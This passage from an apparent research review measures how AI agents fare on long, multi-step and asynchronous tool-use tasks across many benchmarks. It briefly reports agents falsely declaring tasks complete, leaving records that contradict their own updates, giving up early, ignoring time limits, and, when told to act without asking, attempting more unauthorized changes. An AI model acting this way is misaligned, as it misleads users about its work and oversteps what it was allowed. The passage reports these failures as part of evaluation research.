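| Task length | Constant risk ($\kappa = 1$) | An agent with $\kappa = 0.7$ | Humans ($\kappa = 0.37$) |
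|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the half-life | 84% | 77% | 66% |
| The half-life | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the half-life | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| Four times the half-life | 6% | 16% | 31% |

A declining rate does not necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they work through a task. The data compare success on tasks of different lengths and do not show when a run went wrong, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose half of a set of 20-step tasks have a step accuracy of 98% and the other half 92%. The average step accuracy of 95% would predict 36% success, but the actual success rate would be 43% because the easier tasks succeed so often. At greater lengths, the easier tasks would account for nearly all the successes, and the overall risk of failure per step would appear to fall even though it was constant within every task.

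Hamilton's result is therefore good evidence against a single constant rate for all tasks. It doesn't show that multiplication fails within a given task.

### The same work, alone and in a chain

A better comparison keeps the work the same and changes only what comes before it. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) does this for 32 everyday projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. A project can take thousands of steps, and its later parts depend on earlier decisions, computed values and files. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more capable one, but no model completed an entire project.

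Agents also attempted some subtasks in isolation, scored by the same criteria. They did substantially worse on these same subtasks inside the full projects, and the difference can't come from harder problems or stricter scoring.

The drop could still come from inherited errors. Suppose a subtask needs correct results from three earlier ones, and an agent gets each of the four right 80% of the time when the results it needs are correct. Inside the project, the subtask will come out right only about 41% of the time, even if the agent works as well as it would on the subtask alone. The multiplication account also predicts such a drop. Inherited errors could also explain the result on OpenHands' *EvoClaw*, a test of continuous software development. The best system in the initial release scored 38%, at a time when leading agents often scored above 80% on isolated tasks.

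Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, come closest to separating inherited errors from new ones. They used the histories of 140 open-source Python projects to create 280 chains of 20 programming requests each. An agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and works on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results, and the chain continues even if the code fails.

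Ten current agents completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time. If errors were independent and never repaired, the agents would complete $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of 20-request chains. They actually completed 39% without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The two figures are very close, since an accuracy of 94% would give 29% and 96% would give 44%. The failure rate per request stayed between 3% and 6% and did not fall as a chain progressed.

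Multiplying the success rates of single requests gives roughly the share of chains completed without a mistake, but it underestimates the share that end with the code passing all its tests, which was 51%. The extra successes are chains in which an agent missed or broke something and later fixed it. On this evidence, long chains do not fail more often than the success rate on single requests predicts.

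The model's assumptions are still wrong in places. The chains varied greatly in difficulty. For 16% of them, all ten agents failed on the first attempt, and for another 16%, all ten succeeded. If the agents' successes were independent, we would expect fewer than one chain in each group.

Agents also failed about twice as often on requests that started from code broken by an earlier mistake as on requests that started from working code, partly because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. But when agents attempted the same requests on the developers' own code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Cuadron and Gupta counted only failures of the new request's own tests here, so the difference isn't just the old error showing up again.

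When the earlier work had passed its tests, agents did nearly as well building on their own code as on the developers'. The difference was less than 4 points for every model.

Each conversation started fresh, so the damage must have carried over through the code rather than through self-conditioning on earlier answers in the context. A mistake can therefore lead to more mistakes in two ways, through the text a model reads and through the state of the system it is working on. Thinking removed the first effect in the running-sum task, but that is no reason to expect it to remove the second.

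However, the agents made roughly 9 to 37 calls per request in these chains, based on a median of 182 to 739 calls per chain. The study shows that multiplying success rates on short runs predicts success rates on long ones fairly well, but it doesn't show that this works for single calls.

### What happens when agents repair mistakes

Applied to single calls, the formula greatly underestimates success if every mistake counts as fatal. Claude Opus 5 made a median of 401 calls per chain and completed 61.6% of the chains. With a step accuracy of 99% and no repairs, it would complete about 2%. Matching its actual result without repairs would require a step accuracy of about 99.88%.

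It's much more likely that the agent made mistakes and fixed many of them, since most of the successful command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied also included a recovery. A simple way to include this is to suppose that an agent repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes. Only the remaining mistakes count against it, so the horizon becomes roughly

$$H_{0.5} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{(1-p)(1-r)}$$

An agent with 99% step accuracy that repairs 90% of its mistakes can go about as far as one with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. This is a serious problem for LeCun's argument, which assumes that a model can't return to a correct path. But the formula also assumes that repairs take no extra work and that all mistakes are equally repairable, although some, such as a duplicate order, may be harder to undo.

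Agents must also notice a mistake before they can repair it. A mistyped command usually produces an error message, but the mistakes that survived in the BOBA chains had often passed the agent's own tests. The agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the hidden-test failures. At that rate, repair would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5.

Having models review the code did not solve the problem. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some accepted most of the wrong code, and others rejected about half of the correct code.

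A small amount of outside information helped more. After each failed request, the agent was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke more tests that had been passing. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. Restarting from the same code without the failure message did not help.

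More specific feedback helped more. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, telling the model once which tests had failed helped about as much as telling it three times only that something was wrong. After eight rounds of the less specific feedback, more than 40% of the missed requests were still not fixed.

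## What changes when results arrive late or out of order?

In the runs described so far, an agent makes a call, receives the result and then chooses its next step. But real tools are often slow. A supplier may take a day to answer an email, and the tests for a large program may run for an hour. In asynchronous tool use, the model can keep acting while it waits for a call's result or effect.

### Three kinds of delay

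The simplest kind of delay is a late return value. For example, an agent may request a report that a service takes ten minutes to produce. Until the report arrives, the agent has only a record of its request.

A call can also return at once but take effect later. An agent that orders printer paper today gets the reply "order accepted" within a second, but the paper arrives on Thursday. The reply is accurate, but an agent that takes it to mean the paper has arrived will be wrong until Thursday.

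Finally, circumstances may change without any call from the agent, such as when a client revises the brief halfway through a project or a colleague moves a meeting.

The usual transcript fits none of these cases well. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard protocol requires each call to be followed immediately by its result. If a call is slow, the harness has to either stop the model until the result exists or insert a placeholder, such as a note that the call is still running. The paper order gets its result, "Order accepted", on the first day, but nothing in the transcript changes on Thursday unless the agent checks or the harness adds a message. The client's revision doesn't answer any call, so the harness has to pass it on as a new message.

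A transcript records the order of events but not necessarily the time between them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *AgentTime* that a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context. The model doesn't run between requests from the harness, so a wait of one second and a wait of one week leave the same text unless it includes a date.

### Two tasks and five calls

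Late results create a scheduling problem even when every call is easy. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two independent tasks. The first requires the calls $f_1$, $f_3$ and $f_5$, and the second requires $f_2$ and $f_4$. Within each task, each call must wait for the one before it.

Suppose that every call takes ten seconds and that the model needs no time to write one. An agent that waits for each result before making the next call needs 50 seconds. An agent that works on the second task while the first is waiting needs 30:

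| Time | Results that arrive | Calls that start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | None | $f_1$, $f_2$ |
| 10 s | $f_1$, $f_2$ | $f_3$, $f_4$ |
| 20 s | $f_3$, $f_4$ | $f_5$ |
| 30 s | $f_5$ | None |

No schedule can beat 30 seconds, because the three calls of the first task can't overlap.

If $f_2$ takes 25 seconds instead of ten, the results also arrive out of order. The agent starts $f_2$ before $f_3$, but the result of $f_3$ comes back at 20 seconds and that of $f_2$ at 25. Interleaving now takes 35 seconds, compared with 65 in strict sequence. To get there, the agent has to keep track of:

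- which calls are pending, and which task each belongs to
- which later calls depend on them
- which task to resume when a result arrives

A short program could do all of this if it were given the dependencies in advance. A model usually has to infer them from the wording of the tasks, and it may be unable to fill in the arguments of $f_3$ until it has read the result of $f_1$.

### How models handle late results

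AsyncTool turns this example into a test. Its 712 problems each combine two or three short tasks, such as organizing files, trading shares or planning a trip. After every call, the model receives a message that the function is still running. In the paper's worked example, the real result arrives after the model's next call. The delays are simulated and counted in exchanges, not seconds.

Shi and colleagues tested 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The scores of four models show where the difficulty lies. The first two columns are F1 scores, which combine the share of required items the model produced with the share of its output that was required.

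| Model | Choosing functions | Filling in arguments | Individual tasks completed | All tasks in a problem completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 84.1 | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 78.3 | 62.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 60.7% | 31.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 96.1 | 80.5 | 56.8% | 24.4% |

Kimi K2 chose functions as well as GPT-4.1 did but completed far fewer problems. Strict scoring accounts for much of the drop from 96 to 38, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks that handling several tasks at once is a separate skill. If a model has a 67% chance of completing each task, independently of the others, it should complete both tasks in about 45% of pairs and all three in about 30% of triples. With this test's mixture of pairs and triples, it should complete about 36% of problems, slightly less than GPT-4.1 did.

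Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop when a third task is added is also almost exactly what would be expected if the tasks were independent. Its scores, calculated from the detailed results in the appendix, are 42.1% for two tasks and 27.2% for three. If the tasks are independent, a model that completes 42.1% of pairs has about a 65% chance on each task, which predicts 27.3% on triples. The paper's text reports a fall from 42.56% to 32.44%, the largest among the closed models, but 32.44% is Gemini's score on the whole test. When calculated from the appendix, the falls for GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max are all larger than Gemini's.

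A comparison with and without delays is more telling. Shi and colleagues also gave some open models the same kinds of problem with immediate results. Three of these models appear in the main test as well, and combining their scores on two and three tasks gives the following:

| Model | Immediate results | Delayed results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 15.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.9% | 5.3% |

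The delay alone cut all three scores by more than half. These are weak models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

One typical error was continuing a task before its result had arrived. In one problem, the model had to find Alpha Tech's stock symbol, look up the price and buy shares. It requested the symbol but didn't wait for it before asking for the price of "ATGL", when the real symbol was "ALPH". Other models used a tool from one task in another, or forgot one of three tasks and announced that everything was complete. Some of the smaller models switched between tasks often but still scored poorly, because they lost track of what each task was waiting for.

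Longer delays had mixed effects. When results took two exchanges to arrive, GPT-4.1 fell from 38% to 26%, but Qwen-Max rose from 26% to 31%, so chance probably accounts for part of these differences. The instructions may also matter. The prompt printed in the paper requires the model to make one call in every reply or declare all tasks complete, and it includes no instructions for waiting. With two tasks and a two-exchange delay, a model can run out of useful calls before the results arrive.

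The test also doesn't require the model to wait for its last action to finish. In the paper's example of a correct run, the model orders the Alpha Tech shares and says everything is complete while that order is still pending. A careful agent would first check whether the purchase had gone through.

### Letting software do the waiting

Engineers have tried to take some of this burden off the model. Gim, Lee and Zhong (2024), in *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling*, let a model keep writing while its calls run and interrupt it as each result becomes ready. Ginart and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents*, built an event-driven speech agent so that a slow tool does not hold up the conversation. Feng, Mao and colleagues object that such approaches leave the model to judge which new calls are safe while others are pending, and often require changing the model itself.

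Their own system, AsyncFC, instead borrows an idea from programming called a future. A future is a placeholder for a value that doesn't exist yet. It works like this:

1. The model writes an ordinary call, and the harness starts the function in the background.
2. The harness immediately returns a placeholder, which satisfies the rule that each call needs a result.
3. The model continues, and can use the placeholder as an argument in later calls. The harness holds those calls back until the real value is available.
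4. When a function finishes, the harness adds a message that links the placeholder to its value.
5. If the model can't continue without the value, it calls a special function, `await_future`, and waits.

In the Alpha Tech problem, the model could ask for the price of "whatever the first call returns" instead of inventing a symbol. If the first call failed, the harness would cancel the price lookup and any other dependent calls, but let unrelated calls continue.

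Running functions at the same time can be dangerous if one changes data that another reads. AsyncFC therefore runs them one after another by default and saves only the time the model spends writing. Developers can label the data each function reads and changes, which lets the harness run unrelated functions in parallel.

The largest possible speedup is

$$R = \frac{W + F}{\max(W, C)}$$

Here $W$ is the time the model spends writing, $F$ is the total running time of all functions, and $C$ is the running time of the longest chain of dependent functions. In the example with five calls, $F$ is 50 seconds and $C$ is 30. If the model takes one second to write each call, $R$ is 55/30, or about 1.8. Feng, Mao and colleagues measured speedups of 1.26 on web search tasks and 1.40 on software repairs, without a loss of accuracy. They had not trained the models to use placeholders, so existing models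 can evidently already use them.

Many of the model's decisions still depend on the value itself. It can request the price of a share before it has the share's symbol, but it can't decide whether the price is low enough to buy until it has the number. It also has to detect when a result that arrives several steps later contradicts its plan.

Futures don't solve the other two kinds of delay either. The future for the paper order receives its value as soon as the shop accepts the order, days before the paper arrives. A client's revised brief isn't tied to any future, because no call produced it.

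### Effects that come later

Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine business. The agent orders stock from suppliers, and the goods arrive some days later, so it has to remember the order and avoid placing it again. Backlund and Petersson reported that every model they tested had some runs that broke down, and that misread delivery schedules and forgotten orders were among the causes. Those models are now old, but their errors illustrate the problem. Placing an order is an easy tool call, and the mistake comes from treating goods on order as goods in stock, or the reverse.

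The simulation's clock advances only when the agent acts, and new events such as customer purchases arrive together each simulated morning, according to *ARE* (2025), which describes software for building tests of this kind. The agent can therefore think for any length of time without missing anything.

### Can a model tell how much time has passed?

Outside such a simulation, an agent waiting for Thursday has to know when it is Thursday. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested three recent agents: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. They asked each agent how long some of its finished runs had taken. The agents' estimates were close when they had the full record. Sol, for example, was typically off by a factor of 1.07.

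The researchers then removed timestamps and other clues about time from the record. Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' errors grew to about 2.6. Short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Without those questions, the factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The edit also removed the models' hidden reasoning, which may have contained other clues. Still, the result fits the view that these models infer the time from the text and have little other information about it.

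Predicting how long a task will take is harder. Across 222 tasks, the three agents' forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. In an earlier test of six programming and data tasks, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found estimates wrong by a factor of five to ten. An agent's forecasts are therefore a poor guide to when to check on a slow job.

A model with access to a clock may not use it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents how long to work on each task, and every agent could check the time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the researchers asked the agents to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable only about twice as long. This difference remained when the researchers swapped the two models' harnesses, so most of it comes from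 the models. In one case, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a question, but it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

This partly tests obedience, since many tasks don't need the time the researchers requested. Requesting more time raised the score on only about a quarter of the tasks. An agent can also keep time well without doing useful work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

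Some results also become less reliable with time. A stock price from an hour ago is probably out of date, while the radius of the Earth is not. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested whether models account for this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025). They wrote conversations in which a model had already looked something up, varied the time before the user's next question, and asked people whether the model should look it up again. They kept the 3,016 cases on which people largely agreed.

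The main score is the average of two rates: how often the model made a new tool call when people wanted one, and how often it refrained when they didn't. Random guessing scores 50%, and the models scored close to that without timestamps. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, while training on such cases was more promising. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows that a model has to account for how quickly different kinds of information go out of date, as well as how much time has passed.

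Deadlines raise a similar problem. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated the terms of a job under a time limit. The outcomes changed when the models were told the remaining time at every turn, which suggests that they often failed to track it themselves.

### When the clock doesn't stop

Most tests don't count the time a model spends thinking. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools, and the clock keeps running while the model writes. In one task, the agent has to message several colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent must order one itself.

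GPT-5 got the best overall score, 42.1%, when set to think at length. On the tasks that depend on timing, it scored zero. Its results at three levels of thinking show a trade-off between those tasks and ordinary ones that require a series of changes in the right order:

| GPT-5's level of thinking | Ordinary sequences of changes | Tasks that depend on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
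| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

More thinking made the model better at choosing its actions but too slow to carry them out on time. Froger and colleagues confirmed this by rerunning the timed tasks without counting the time the model spent writing. GPT-5's score rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5's original zero was therefore due more to its speed than to its understanding of time. But GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the tasks, so speed wasn't the only problem. Some tasks require several actions within a short period, and the test's harness can't always manage this because it allows only one call per step.

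Later models have done better. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three on a smaller selection of these tasks. As single agents in a ReAct loop, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 22% on timed tasks, Gemini 3 Flash 25% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 28%, compared with 56% to 84% on search tasks. Each figure comes from only about 32 tasks, and none of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026. Two of the three are built for speed, which should help them on timed tasks.

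### When the brief changes

Gaia2 also tests changes that the agent didn't cause. In one task, the user is going to view a property with a friend called Kaida, and the agent has to update the calendar if Kaida suggests another property or time. The harness adds new notifications to the context before each step, so the agent doesn't need to look for Kaida's reply. GPT-5 still completed only 40% of such tasks, compared with 69% of tasks that required an ordinary sequence of changes.

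Plans fixed in advance do particularly badly on tasks with changing requirements. Feng, Li and colleagues compared single agents with AutoAgents, a system that sets up a team of agents and their work plan before starting. The single agents completed 19% to 38% of these tasks, depending on the model and the harness, while AutoAgents completed none with any of the three models. This result shows that a harness can lower performance.

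In professional projects, a change may also affect work that the agent has already finished. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 11 real projects with help from experts in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The projects contain 150 subtasks and 661 input files, 423 of which arrive after the work has begun. New materials and feedback from simulated clients arrive between 2 and 15 times per project. The agent keeps its own files throughout, so an early mistake remains until the agent corrects it.

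The best of seven systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 65.0 out of 100 on its final deliveries. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 63.7. Liu and colleagues inspected the files and found cases in which an agent had recorded a change without carrying it through:

- In a financial review, a client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent wrote the new figure in a change note but left the old one in the table that fed its calculations.
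- In an interior design project, the client replaced a dressing table with a chest of drawers. The agent noted the new requirement, but its list of current decisions still said to keep the dressing table.
- In a data project, the closing memo said that some missing data had arrived. The task list still gave the missing data as the reason for the delay.
- In an audit, the summary said that nobody had verified whether the records were complete. The detailed workpaper still claimed that they were.

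In the audit, all seven systems met the four requirements that dealt directly with the reviewer's comments. Only four systems made the necessary changes in the other affected files, and only one left a clear trail between those files. The agents had evidently read the feedback, so those that fell short had failed to work out what else it affected.

Every system also scored 11 to 19 points lower on its final delivery than on its individual subtasks. Late information is only one possible reason, because the final assessment also adds requirements, such as agreement between files. The results show that current agents fail to carry changes through, but Liu and colleagues didn't run the same projects with all the materials available from the start, so it's unknown how much easier the projects would be if nothing changed.

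Agents did sometimes repair earlier work. In a forensic accounting project, Claude failed to submit a required workbook and scored zero on that subtask. During the next subtask, it noticed that the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 transactions, because its new analysis referred to it. It finished with the highest score of any system on that project. The agent needed the missing file for its next subtask, whereas nothing in the financial review stopped the agent from calculating with the old payment.

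## How well do current models manage long runs?

Current models write single tool calls well, but their results on long runs vary widely. In June 2026, the best agent completed only a fifth of the tasks in a demanding test of computer use. By October, teams of agents had finished computer-checked proofs of two famous theorems, one in 11 days and the other in 24.

### Short tasks on the Berkeley leaderboard

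The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is one of the most cited tests of tool calling. In its single-turn items, the model gets a request and some function descriptions, and must write the correct call or several independent calls. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) scores each call by comparing its function and arguments with a reference answer. Other parts test whether a model refrains from making a call when it should, and whether it can work with software whose state changes.

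Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, ran 14 models on 309 single-turn items from the fourth version of the test. With ordinary tool calls, scores ranged from 66.7% for GPT-5-nano to 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models did not do better. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 81.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, scored 72.2%.

OpenAI's models probably didn't become worse at writing calls over those two years. The scorer removes punctuation and capital letters and then requires each argument to match the reference, so a sensible argument in different words can still fail. Results on a harder set of items also suggest this. On 52 items that required chains of 2 to 20 calls, with each result feeding into the next call, the 14 models averaged 88%, compared with 79% on the single-turn items. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 73.5% on the single-turn items and 98.1%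 on the chains. The chains were easier because a model could often work out the intermediate values itself, but dependence between calls is evidently not enough to make a sequence of twenty simple calls hard.

The leaderboard's multi-turn part consists of 800 conversations in which a scripted user sends requests and the model works in simulated software. Liu and Han (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on these conversations in *Asking Earns Nothing*, and it scored only 34.0%, compared with 79.3% on Patel and colleagues' single-turn items. Much of that drop comes from the scoring. In half of the conversations, one request lacks a value or a function that the model needs, and under the official instructions, the model should ask for it. The scorer skips that request. The scripted user can't answer questions, and a model that asks again later fails the whole conversation.

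Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 to act directly and not to ask. Its score on conversations with a missing value rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, but it also attempted twice as many unauthorized changes on the incomplete requests. They then compared 223 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the value was included. GPT-5.4 was the best of seven models at acting on the complete requests and holding back on the incomplete ones, scoring 80.7%. It ranked sixth by the official score on the same incomplete conversations.

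The test's official protocol also counts a conversation as a failure if it exceeds the model's context window. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) reran the conversations with small open models and found that this happened in up to 62 of the 200 long-context conversations.

### About twenty turns: Toolathlon

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a longer test, Toolathlon, built from 32 applications with 604 tools. Its 108 tasks take about 20 turns each, where a turn is one response from the model and may include several tool calls. In one task, the agent has to find students' homework in an email inbox, run each program, and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest version counts. After each task, a script checks the final state of the applications.

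In October 2025, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks in one attempt and 20.4% in all three attempts. By March 2026, the project's leaderboard, also called *The Tool Decathlon*, listed GPT-5.4 at 54.6%. Later in 2026, AI companies reported scores of about 80% on Toolathlon-Verified, a different version of the test, so the rise from 39% to 80% reflects changes to the test as well as better models. The rise from 39% to 55% is easier to interpret because it took place on the original leaderboard, although the companies' choice of thinking level also affects scores.

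Li, Zhao and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's overall success and how often its calls produced errors when executed. They suggest that models can learn how a tool works from error messages. Calls to tools that didn't exist seemed more harmful, but the leading models made few of these. Most models still did worse in runs that contained a failed call than in runs without one. The two findings are compatible because a difficult task tends to produce more errors and more failures for any given model, while a model that explores more may hit more errors and also complete more tasks.

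The number of turns was also a poor guide to difficulty. When the researchers divided the tasks into three groups by average number of turns, the shortest group was generally the easiest. But the middle and longest groups were about equally hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest. The researchers suspect that models often failed because they stopped before looking at all the available information. Very long tool outputs appeared in roughly 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those runs.

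### Hundreds of calls: OSWorld 2.0

The gap between short and long tasks is especially large for agents that operate a desktop computer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file a travel expense claim, which requires the agent to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account, find the employee's details in an earlier report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 calls per task, while tasks in the original OSWorld take about 30 steps.

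In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original test.

All-or-nothing scoring explains less of this drop than one might expect. Tasks average 27 checkpoints, each worth partial credit, and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the total credit. Since completed tasks receive full credit, the tasks it didn't complete must have averaged about 43%, so they typically failed by much more than one small detail.

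Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. Each of these groups is small, since there were only 108 tasks in total. Raising GPT-5.5's limit from 150 turns to 300 or 500 left its score near 14%.

The researchers found that agents were good at individual actions, such as clicking and writing code. They failed because they forgot stated requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped the final check. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. The same kinds of failure appeared in the command-line and office runs described earlier.

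However, besides making the new tasks longer, the researchers deliberately included hidden information, conflicting records and changing circumstances, any of which could defeat an agent in a short task too. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) shows a much smaller drop. Its tasks chain an average of 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on them in September 2026, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The two drops aren't directly comparable because OSWorld-Pro has its own way of scoring progress, but they suggest that dependent subgoals alone don't cause a collapse. Opus 5 occasionally completed every subgoal and then carried on with irrelevant actions, in some cases for more than 50 steps.

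### More of the same work: SkillHorizon

A better way to study length is to keep the kind of work the same and add more of it. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) does this in seven simulated businesses, including a logistics firm and a factory. Its software combines small jobs into larger tasks in which some jobs need the results of others, share limited resources or have to be redone after a change. A rule-based program then completes each task with the same tools the agents will use, which proves the task is possible. The size of a task is the number of tokens in that program's calls and results. There are five sizes, from about 64,000 tokens to a million, and 210 tasks of each size.

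The table shows the share of tasks that each of five models completed at the smallest and largest task sizes. The last column is a prediction from the multiplication account, which treats a million-token task as sixteen independent 64,000-token tasks.

| Model | 64,000 tokens | One million tokens | Prediction for one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 52.4% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 22.9% | 5% |
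| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 8.1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 26.2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 1.9% | Less than 0.1% |

Every model's score fell sharply but stayed above the prediction. Large differences between the businesses explain at least part of the gap. At the largest size, Grok completed 83% of the logistics tasks, while none of the five models completed any of the factory or research tasks. A model's strongest areas keep its average up, as with the mixtures of easy and hard tasks discussed earlier.

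In some cases, performance fell much faster than multiplication predicts. Gemini completed 97% of the smallest field maintenance tasks and none of the largest, where multiplication predicts about 58%. Both completion rates come from only 30 tasks each, and Liu, Su and colleagues singled out this example because it was extreme. But the drop is hard to attribute to chance, because Gemini met 98.6% of the individual goals within the smallest tasks and 4.6% of those within the largest.

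As tasks grew, the average share of goals that the other models met fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. If the number of goals didn't affect an agent's chance of meeting each one, the agent would still complete fewer whole tasks as they grew, but this share would stay the same. Errors inherited from earlier jobs could explain some of the fall. Another cause is that agents gave up. Liu, Su and colleagues looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs at the smallest task size and 54.0% at the largest, the agent had met less than a quarter of the goals and had more than half of its permitted calls left.

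Agents also became worse at fixing mistakes as tasks grew. When one of their results failed a check, they corrected it within seven further attempts 88% of the time in the smallest tasks and 73% in the largest. Even agents that met nearly all the individual goals could fail the task as a whole. In the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 86% of the goals but completed none of the tasks.

These results are the clearest evidence so far that more work of the same kind can make an agent fail in new ways. They don't completely isolate the effect of length, because larger tasks also have more connections between their parts. The agents' harness began summarizing older material once the context reached an estimated 200,000 tokens, so agents on the largest tasks may have worked from summaries. Three of the five models are fast "Flash" versions rather than the strongest models their developers offer.

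### Everyday requests: ShellBench

The strongest current models do better on everyday requests, but they still fail often. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million requests from users of personal assistants. A typical request is about 43 words long, but the agent has to answer it from a workspace with a median of 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%.

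An agent passes only if it meets every criterion, and some failures are less serious than the scores make them look. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. In 331 attempts, the only fault was that the answer didn't name the files that supported it. The request asked for those files, so this is a real omission, similar to the forgotten requirements in OSWorld 2.0, but it's a much smaller problem for the user than a booking at a closed restaurant.

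GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks and was also one of the models tested, which is a reason to give little weight to the 1.1 points that separate the top three.

### Success once and success every time

Repeated attempts can show whether a model tends to fail on the same tasks each time, as they did for GPT-4o on τ-bench. Koc (2026) reports in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that GPT-6 Astra solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success, the figures would be about 95% and 24%. Astra was therefore fairly consistent, solving some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

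*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) studied this more thoroughly with Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated office tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. For example, an agent might have to change a hotel booking after checking the company's policy and asking the customer for missing details. An attempt fails if the final database has any missing, wrong or extra changes compared with the correct one. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

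Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%. It completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. If its attempts were independent and had the same chance of success on every task, the second figure would be

$$0.665^{20} \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%. The actual result is more than a thousand times higher, so its failures must have clustered on particular tasks. On the 52.5% of tasks that it failed at least once, it succeeded in about 36% of attempts.

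Kimi K3's average success rate was 57.4%, only nine points below Opus 5's, but it completed just 17.6% of the tasks on every attempt. On the rest, it succeeded in about 48% of attempts. A company could test which tasks Opus 5 handles reliably and give it only those, but the same approach would leave Kimi K3 with far fewer tasks.

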